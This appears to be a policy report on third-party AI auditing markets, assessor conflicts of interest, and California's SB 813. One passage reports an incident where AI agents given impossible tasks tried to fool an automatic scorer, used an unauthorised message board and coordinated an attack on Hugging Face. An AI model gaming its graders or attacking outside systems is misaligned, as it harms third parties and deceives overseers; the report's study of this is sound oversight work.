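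Political conditions have also become more favourable to auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois Act and both of California's auditor laws, though they would prefer a federal standard. Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing and independent verification. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She may be right about the number of bills, but none of the several audit bills California produced in 2025 led to a compulsory audit that year.

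### What the Illinois market could be worth

There is no official count yet of the developers that Illinois will cover. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 1, 2027, and Morrison Foerster notes that the state will publish a list of those that do. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini both say that most of the Act takes effect in January 2027 and only the framework and audit duties start in 2028, although Cooley gives January 2028 as the start date for the whole Act. Auditors should therefore be able to identify most of their potential clients well before the first compulsory audit.

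Until then, the number has to be estimated from the Act's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits twice a year under the federal draft of June 2026, which gives a low estimate of four. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test and train large models, so seven is a reasonable middle estimate if all three have crossed the computing threshold. Foreign developers and fast-growing start-ups might raise the number to 12. Better training methods could lower it, because a developer that built a competitive model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the Act.

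There is little public evidence on fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund for independent assessments. They calculated that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what S&P 500 companies pay for financial audits. This figure is a proposed contribution rather than an auditor's quoted price, and it would pay for broader work than Illinois requires.

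The Illinois audit may cost much less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor does not have to test the model or judge its safeguards. Eight specialists working for three months, at $500,000 each per year including overheads, would cost $1 million. That figure is invented, but it is a plausible lower bound for an audit of a large company. The table multiplies the three estimates of the number of developers by three possible fees.

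| Developers covered | $1 million per audit | $10 million per audit | $50 million per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 million a year | $40 million a year | $200 million a year |
| 7 | $7 million a year | $70 million a year | $350 million a year |
| 12 | $12 million a year | $120 million a year | $600 million a year |

The early market will probably be nearer the left of the table than the right. A $10 million audit would cost more than the fine for skipping it, which is at most $3 million even for a repeat violation. Companies as prominent as OpenAI and Google are unlikely to break the law openly to save the difference. But the low penalty gives them little financial reason to choose a thorough, expensive auditor when a cheaper one would satisfy the Act.

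Even the highest figure in the table is less than a tenth of the £6.53 billion that Frontier Economics forecast for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035. The comparison is rough, because the table shows sales and the forecast measures gross value added. The forecast also covers every kind of AI assurance, so the industry would need customers such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers to approach that total. A founder who cites such a forecast to justify a frontier audit firm is mostly counting customers that other firms would serve.

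The invented firm needed a gain of $30 million. Suppose it wins a third of the middle market, in which seven developers pay $10 million each, and keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit. It would make a profit of $4.7 million a year on revenue of $23.3 million, so it would need more than six years to earn the $30 million. If the fee were $1 million, it would need about 64 years. The Illinois duty could support a few small specialist teams or a department in a large accounting firm, but by itself it would hardly justify a large venture investment.

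With so few clients, an auditor would also depend heavily on each one. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its revenue if one leaves. Some other professions limit a single client to 15 percent of a firm's fees. To stay under that limit, a firm that did only Illinois audits would have to audit all seven developers in the middle estimate, which would leave no work for its rivals. If the Act covered only four developers, the firm could not stay under the limit.

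More state laws would not necessarily solve this problem. If another state copied the Illinois thresholds, its law would cover the same developers, and one audit might satisfy both states with a few additions. Demand would then survive a repeal in Illinois, but it would not be much larger. Twice-yearly audits, as in the June federal draft, would add work. A law would create many clients only if it covered companies that use AI as well as those that build frontier models.

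### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city enacted the law in late 2021, postponed it twice while writing the rules, and put it into effect in July 2023.

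That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how much its recruiters relied on the score. Each employer makes this judgement itself, and outsiders have no way to check it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody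 can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The count also misses some audits that employers paid for. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had bought an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to do this. The audits it requires include impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and federal agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a low one gives applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for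 a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

Some posted audits may have been voluntary, so counting them all could overstate the demand the law created. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell students or offered many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

A longer search found more audits, but still not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44, posted by 31 organisations and produced by 11 auditors. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for 56 percent of the reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent used software to track job applications. Not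 all such software falls under the law.

Suppose, as an invented price, that each report cost $20,000. All 44 reports would then have brought in $880,000 over about 16 months, or $80,000 per auditor. Even if employers bought ten audits for every one they posted, the total would be $8.8 million. The rules also let employers that use the same tool combine their data, so several employers can use one analysis. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports from different employers.

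Repeat business was weak too. Audits are supposed to be annual, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have taken the report down or hidden it better. Auditors who assumed every client would return in 2024 would have expected almost twice as many repeat audits as the researchers found.

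New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, poorly, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

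The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, though they work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit. Since applicants usually cannot tell whether an employer's tool falls under the law, a system that waits for complaints will probably keep missing most violations.

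The New York evidence suggests that a weakly enforced mandate creates little demand for audits, but it cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to weak enforcement. The law's narrow definition of a covered tool would have limited sales even with strict inspectors. Some employers also avoided the audit by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law (Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). If the city strengthens enforcement as promised and the number of posted audits rises sharply while the definition stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a major cause of the low demand.

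For a firm deciding whether to wait for a law, compliance matters as much as the chance that the law will pass. If only a quarter of the covered companies bought audits, the $30 million gain in the break-even example would shrink to $7.5 million. The firm would have spent $12 million to get it, so it would lose money even if the law were certain to pass.

Illinois should have less trouble with companies that quietly skip the audit. Its law will cover perhaps a dozen well-known developers at most, its thresholds are numerical, and the attorney general will receive the reports. Developers do have discretion over their frameworks, which they write themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several current frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that fills its framework with such promises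 can obey the law with only a short, cheap audit.

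## Whether payment by the assessed company changes the findings

Each large frontier developer covered by the Illinois Act will choose and pay its own auditor. A specialist auditor may have only two or three such clients, which gives it an obvious reason to be lenient. Researchers have measured how much such pressure changes findings in pollution control and bond rating, but there is little direct evidence in AI. Some of the clearest signs of influence in AI come from assessors that took no fee.

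### How a developer can influence its assessor

A developer that finds one assessor too strict can hire another. The second firm doesn't have to be dishonest, because the developer can choose one whose honest opinion suits it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

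The hope of repeat business can also affect an assessor's judgement. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each yearly audit. Each year, the developer is 90 percent likely to rehire the auditor if its reports please the developer, and 50 percent likely if they don't. The auditor can expect nine more audits in the first case (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and one in the second (0.5 ÷ 0.5). Leniency is therefore worth eight audits, or $1.6 million in profit, even though the fee for each audit doesn't depend on what the report concludes.

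An assessor that sells a developer other services risks losing those contracts as well as the assessment work. This could apply to Accenture, a large consultancy. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with it to set up a full evaluation practice.

Individual assessors may have their own conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will come from AI companies, and that former employees usually cannot sell their shares for some time. An assessor might also hope to work for the developer later.

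Whether or not it pays the assessor, a developer can also control what the assessor sees and says by deciding which version of a model to hand over and for how long, which questions are in scope, and what the assessor may publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. But one extract requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though the extract doesn't limit the reasons for which it may refuse approval. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

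### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, much as AI developers will in Illinois. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they made four changes:

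1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the problem was not just a few bad firms. The plants under the new system also polluted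 less, by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

The trial introduced all four changes at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to payment. A central fund without the repeat measurements might have achieved far less.

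A study of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A bond rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and a higher grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors paid Standard & Poor's for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same 797 corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

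The rise in ratings was concentrated in bonds from which the agency could expect higher fees and in bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a generous rating. A general change in Standard & Poor's methods would not obviously produce that pattern. The study suggests that the same agency rated companies more generously when they paid for the ratings. It does not show that the new ratings were less accurate, because the old ones could have been too harsh.

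The most famous failure involved Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon collapsed too. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that "financial dependence undermines oversight", but one scandal cannot show how often payment by the client changes an audit's findings.

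Some research on financial auditing suggests that higher fees do not always make auditors more lenient. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the company might not survive. Auditors who earned more from a client, for auditing or other services, were no less likely to give the warning. The researchers thought that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation probably outweighed the wish to keep a client happy. Payment by the client may therefore do less harm where auditors expect a faulty report to damage their reputation or get them sued.

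### What carries over to AI

The Illinois system will resemble the old one in Gujarat. In the bond study, ratings rose most where the expected fees were high, which is another reason for concern. A contract with a frontier developer could supply a third or more of a specialist auditor's income.

Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation will probably restrain AI auditors less than it restrains accountants. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean audit, everyone can see that the auditor may have missed something. A careless audit of catastrophic risk may never be discovered, because even a poorly protected model will probably not cause a catastrophe in any given year.

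Gujarat's remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke, and a second team can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability if the developer still makes the same version available. But no instrument can check whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, and two honest auditors might disagree. Random assignment is also easier with hundreds of plants than with four to twelve developers and a handful of qualified assessors.

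AI assessors may be harder to influence than the auditors in Gujarat. Many of them went into the field because they worry about dangerous AI, and journalists and other researchers read their reports closely. Both probably help, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The effect may shrink as the field grows and firms hire people who see auditing as an ordinary job.

### Influence without payment

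AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 shows how much a developer can control without paying. In this "double-blind" test, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model both went into a secure enclave that ran only code both sides had approved. AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google could not see the questions or, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model's answers.

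This arrangement made it much harder for Google to cheat by training its model on the test questions, because Google never saw them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's own account of the project, compares such training to a student peeking at an exam paper. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* explains that the test still relied on Google in some ways. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, Google's services helped confirm that it was genuine, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although it could not inspect all of the code.

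AVERI graded the answers itself and took no payment, yet the public got no safety score. There is no sign that Google suppressed a bad result. The partners presented the project as a trial of the method, the numerical part of AVERI's confidential report was small, and the model was one of Google's cheapest and least powerful. Still, people deciding whether to trust Gemini learned nothing about its safety from the test, so a fee could hardly have made the published result less informative.

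METR's review of an OpenAI incident produced far more public information. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, hundreds of the agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

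Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to have AI agents analyse the records. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions in advance, including what the agents under investigation did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

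The missing part on training matters because it could show whether the same thing is likely to happen again. According to MINT Research, OpenAI's own report, published the same day, found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. METR's review did not check this account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier called for much deeper access in such cases, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

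OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back to examine more data, and it gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

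Free credits create less dependence than fees because METR cannot pay salaries with them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control. Across 12 African evaluation projects, the paper found that evaluators who designed their own tests but lacked control over the computing power, funding or model access they needed were never more than partly independent. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to test a model harshly without risking access to it. The definition is still sensible, and METR would have trouble meeting it for unreleased models.

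In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies and give them access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

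Those criteria deal well with money but less well with control over publication. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since evaluators with this much access will see information that competitors would want. But a company that decides what counts as a secret could also hide an embarrassing result.

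The developer also still decides how much access assessors get. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised two months earlier.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these connections would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for accountants. But a few hundred people specialise in this work and many of them know one another, so a strict ban on friendships would leave very few assessors. Gyges's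 other main objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

### Whether AI assessors have softened their findings

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI assessor changing a finding because the developer paid it, and no AI equivalent of the Gujarat trial. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of good behaviour. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Contracts and the drafts that would show what changed are usually private.

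The closest thing to direct evidence is a footnote in METR's report on the OpenAI incident. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI, so the effect may have been small. But METR had refused a fee and was unusually open about the pressure. A firm that also relied on OpenAI for income would have had more reason to avoid a harsh report, and less reason to disclose that this had influenced its decisions.

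Researchers could test more directly whether payment biases the findings. A donor could pay a second team to repeat a sample of the evaluations that developers paid for, without knowing the first team's results. If the teams paid by developers consistently reported fewer dangers than the teams paid by the donor, that would be good evidence of bias. Assessors could also deposit their first drafts with a trusted body, which could compare them with the published reports and describe the differences without revealing trade secrets. Both methods would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring it.

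### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its AI capital spending, so a company that spent $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

In the example of the $200,000 audits, the fund would remove the $1.6 million reward for leniency, because the developer would no longer decide whom to hire next year. But if most assessors relied on a single fund for work, they would have good reason not to upset the people who ran it.

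Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum bring the companies together and provide the first money. That could start the fund quickly, but companies that join voluntarily can leave. Kalkar and colleagues see this weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust so that it would not pay the board directly, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

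They therefore want the law to make companies pay. Assessors would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would check their expertise and security before comparing prices. The company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would also set money aside for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessors could block the repeats. This is fairly close to the Gujarat system, which also used repeat measurements. Chowdhury's evaluation company, Humane Intelligence, might win work from such a fund.

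One precedent that Kalkar and colleagues cite is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and collects compulsory fees from American public companies. Those companies still hire their own auditors, so the board shows that a compulsory levy can work, but not that a fund can assign thousands of audits. The drug review fees they also cite are a closer match. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have helped to pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and they can't take a drug to a more lenient reviewer. However, that system relies on a large public agency, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs do not exist yet.

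Even with a fund, the law would also have to guarantee assessors access and limit redaction. Otherwise, a developer could pay its contribution and still offer them an old model, a short visit and a strict confidentiality agreement.

### Other remedies

A government could leave the company to pay for the audit but not let it choose the auditor. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. For AI, a state agency could pick an auditor from a list of qualified firms without having to set up a fund or collect a levy. The agency would need enough technical knowledge to choose well and would have to resist lobbying over the list.

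Rotation makes a developer change assessors after a set period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends it because assessors who return repeatedly can become too familiar with the company. Rotation also makes leniency less profitable. If the auditor in the earlier example could serve a developer for no more than five years, it could expect 3.1 further audits by pleasing the developer and 0.9 by displeasing it. The reward for leniency would fall from $1.6 million to about $430,000. But each new assessor would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. And if only three firms could do the work, they might hope to get their old clients back a few years later.

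Revenue caps limit how much an assessor can earn from the companies it assesses. The 10 percent cap in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* suits a research charity, but a commercial auditor could not stay in business under it. A cap can also miss financial dependence within a large firm. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, well under 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so Andersen would have met almost any such cap, even though the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it much more than the firm did.

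Disclosure is cheaper than any of these. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, resources, control over the analysis and openness about methods. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by reporting whether a developer paid for each assessment, never accepting payment that depends on the results, and publishing its own report where disclosure is appropriate. Developers can flag confidential business information for removal but have no authority to hide poor performance, and SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

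Unlike most of the other remedies, these rules address control over publication as well as money. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and an assessor that insists on it may lose the job to one that doesn't. Disclosing a conflict of interest also doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a favourable report still can't tell whether the payment affected it.

California's SB 813 forbids designated verification organisations to accept fees that depend on the result. A developer could not offer $1 million for a clean report and $500,000 for a critical one. An explicit promise to renew the contract after a clean report would probably break the rule too. An unspoken expectation of renewal would not, so the auditor in the earlier example could obey the law and still have $1.6 million to gain from leniency. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, the designated organisations must report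 each year on funding changes relevant to their independence, which may help the state notice when one comes to rely on a single developer.

Kalkar and colleagues would add that assessors should not earn more for finding more failures. An assessor paid for each failure it finds would have a reason to report trivial ones, and developers would then have good reason to ignore its reports.

### The case for fees at market rates

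Supporters of fees say the field cannot wait for a perfect arrangement. Apollo Research and OpenAI both see payment as a way to build a properly funded field. Even Koivula and Tlaie, who want to end direct payment, think donations are too unpredictable and too small to support a large industry. If assessors refused all fees before a fund existed, fewer people would test models, and developers would check more of their own work.

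Fees also spare donors from subsidising developers. SecureBio asks to be reimbursed for its costs in some cases and declines payment in others, which suggests that an assessor can decide case by case whether to charge, if it discloses each decision to readers.

METR's and AVERI's experience also supports the case for charging fees. Neither took money from the developers, yet developers still influenced what they could examine or what the public learned. If most of the influence comes from control over access, an assessor that refuses fees gives up a lot of income for little extra independence.

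An assessor that takes no money from developers can refuse bad terms and still pay its staff. METR could have refused OpenAI's conditions without losing revenue, though it would have lost its chance to investigate. A firm that earned a third of its income from OpenAI would have risked losing that income as well. Developers can already put pressure on assessors by controlling access, and fees add to that pressure. An assessor that takes fees therefore needs stronger protection for its freedom to publish.

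The risk that payment by the developer will bias the findings depends on who will use them. A developer that hires testers to find faults it wants to fix has little reason to pay for a favorable report, and charging market rates is a sensible way to expand this work. The risk is much greater when the public or a regulator will rely on the report. For those assessments, the results from Gujarat are a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose the assessor, even if the developer still pays.

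## Whether assurance providers shape the rules in their own favour

Suppose an audit law creates a market worth $60 million a year, split equally among ten firms. The law brings each firm $6 million a year in extra revenue, so all ten have a reason to lobby for it. Each also has a reason to lobby for an entry condition that five of its rivals cannot meet, because its revenue would then double to $12 million. If the state adopts one firm's test as the official method, the other firms must pay to rebuild theirs.

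Legislators still need to consult these firms. People who have tested frontier models know how long a good test takes, which records a developer can withhold and which promises in a safety framework are too vague to check. Without that advice, a legislature might require a test that doesn't exist. An assurance firm's support for an audit law is therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to favour the firms they govern or enrich. A clause that enriches the firm and does little for the public would be better evidence, especially if a drafter with no financial interest would have left it out.

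California's SB 813 offers the best test, because the organisation behind the bill hoped to work under it.

### SB 813 in 2025

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. A month later he replaced the whole text, as the versions on CalMatters show. Under the new bill, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would defeat the victim's lawsuit unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

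This protection covered both the model's developer and companies that used the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts its vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. The committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill doubted whether any American organisation could qualify "other than perhaps the sponsor".

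The legal protection would have made certificates very valuable. If a developer expected to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, and a certificate would defeat 90 percent of them by value, the certificate would be worth $18 million a year to the developer, however little the certifier's tests improved safety. With only a few certifiers, each could probably charge much of that sum.

The bill did little to stop certifiers from abusing this position. Applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not change the plans they submitted. The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards. Hadfield and Clark's theory of regulatory markets relies on the government to prevent this, but the committee questioned whether the attorney general could monitor the certifiers continuously. Sen. Jerry McNerney's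 office described the certifiers as non-profit panels, but the committee found that essentially any entity could apply to become one.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. A certificate would create only a presumption, which evidence could overturn, that the developer had taken due care, and companies that only used the model would get no protection. The attorney general would also have to write conflict-of-interest rules requiring MROs to report on their boards, their donors and their income from certification. The bill still stalled in a Senate committee on May 23, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

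### SB 813 in 2026

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the legal protection. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. That month, the California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted an argument in which Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. But the board does not audit companies, whereas an IVO would have set requirements for AI models and then certified the models that met them.

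By July, the commission was to write the standards itself, in two tiers. The lower tier would test whether an AI system complied with state law, and the higher tier would test whether it went substantially further. IVOs would specialise in the higher tier, and outside experts could submit standards for it. An assurance firm could therefore have proposed its own method and, if the commission adopted it, sold assessments against it.

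Some concerns about the commission had nothing to do with assurance firms. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology, which has duties under California's existing frontier law, feared that two state bodies would give conflicting recommendations. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could understand every industry that uses AI. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers.

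| Version | Who would approve the assessors | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit | Stated role for accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Complete defence to most injury and damage claims | None |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | Presumption of due care, which evidence could overturn | None |
| January 2026 | A new commission | None | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive | A seat on the commission, and consultation |
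| August 24, 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive | Consultation |
| Enacted September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive | None by name |

The enacted text gives an audited company very little legal help. In 2025, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a law calling an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case may change little. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, worried that this wording could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". If companies' lawyers agree, assurance firms will gain some customers. But an audit that cut the imaginary developer's expected claims by 5 percent would be worth $1 million a year, compared with $18 million for the original certificate.

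Assurance firms gained more from a late change to the payment rules. The August 24 text barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on a company it assessed. Two days later, an amendment removed the word "financial" and allowed IVOs to charge the company reasonable market rates. The Assembly's summary of the amended bill still described IVOs as financially independent.

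A firm that earned half its income from one developer would probably have failed the first test, but it could pass the second if it satisfied the state that the money did not affect its judgement. The change had a practical justification, since the bill created no fund to pay assessors and a strict ban might have left them relying on donors. But a drafter with no stake in the industry could have kept the ban and defined dependence as, say, more than 15 percent of a firm's revenue.

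Anthropic, which such firms might assess, released a framework in June 2026 that called for government money or pooled funding so that evaluators could stay financially independent of any given developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 813 even though the bill provides neither kind of funding.

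### Who supported and opposed the bill

Most of SB 813's supporters did not sell assurance. They included the children's charity Children Now, the privacy group Oakland Privacy, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and several AI safety groups. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that reviews how California's government works, also supported the bill, mainly because it wanted a central body to oversee AI policy, which the enacted law does not create.

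Eticas, which audits algorithms, had an obvious commercial interest. A company called Meridian Governance also supported the bill, but the legislature's lists give only its name, so they don't show what it sells or whether it expected to profit.

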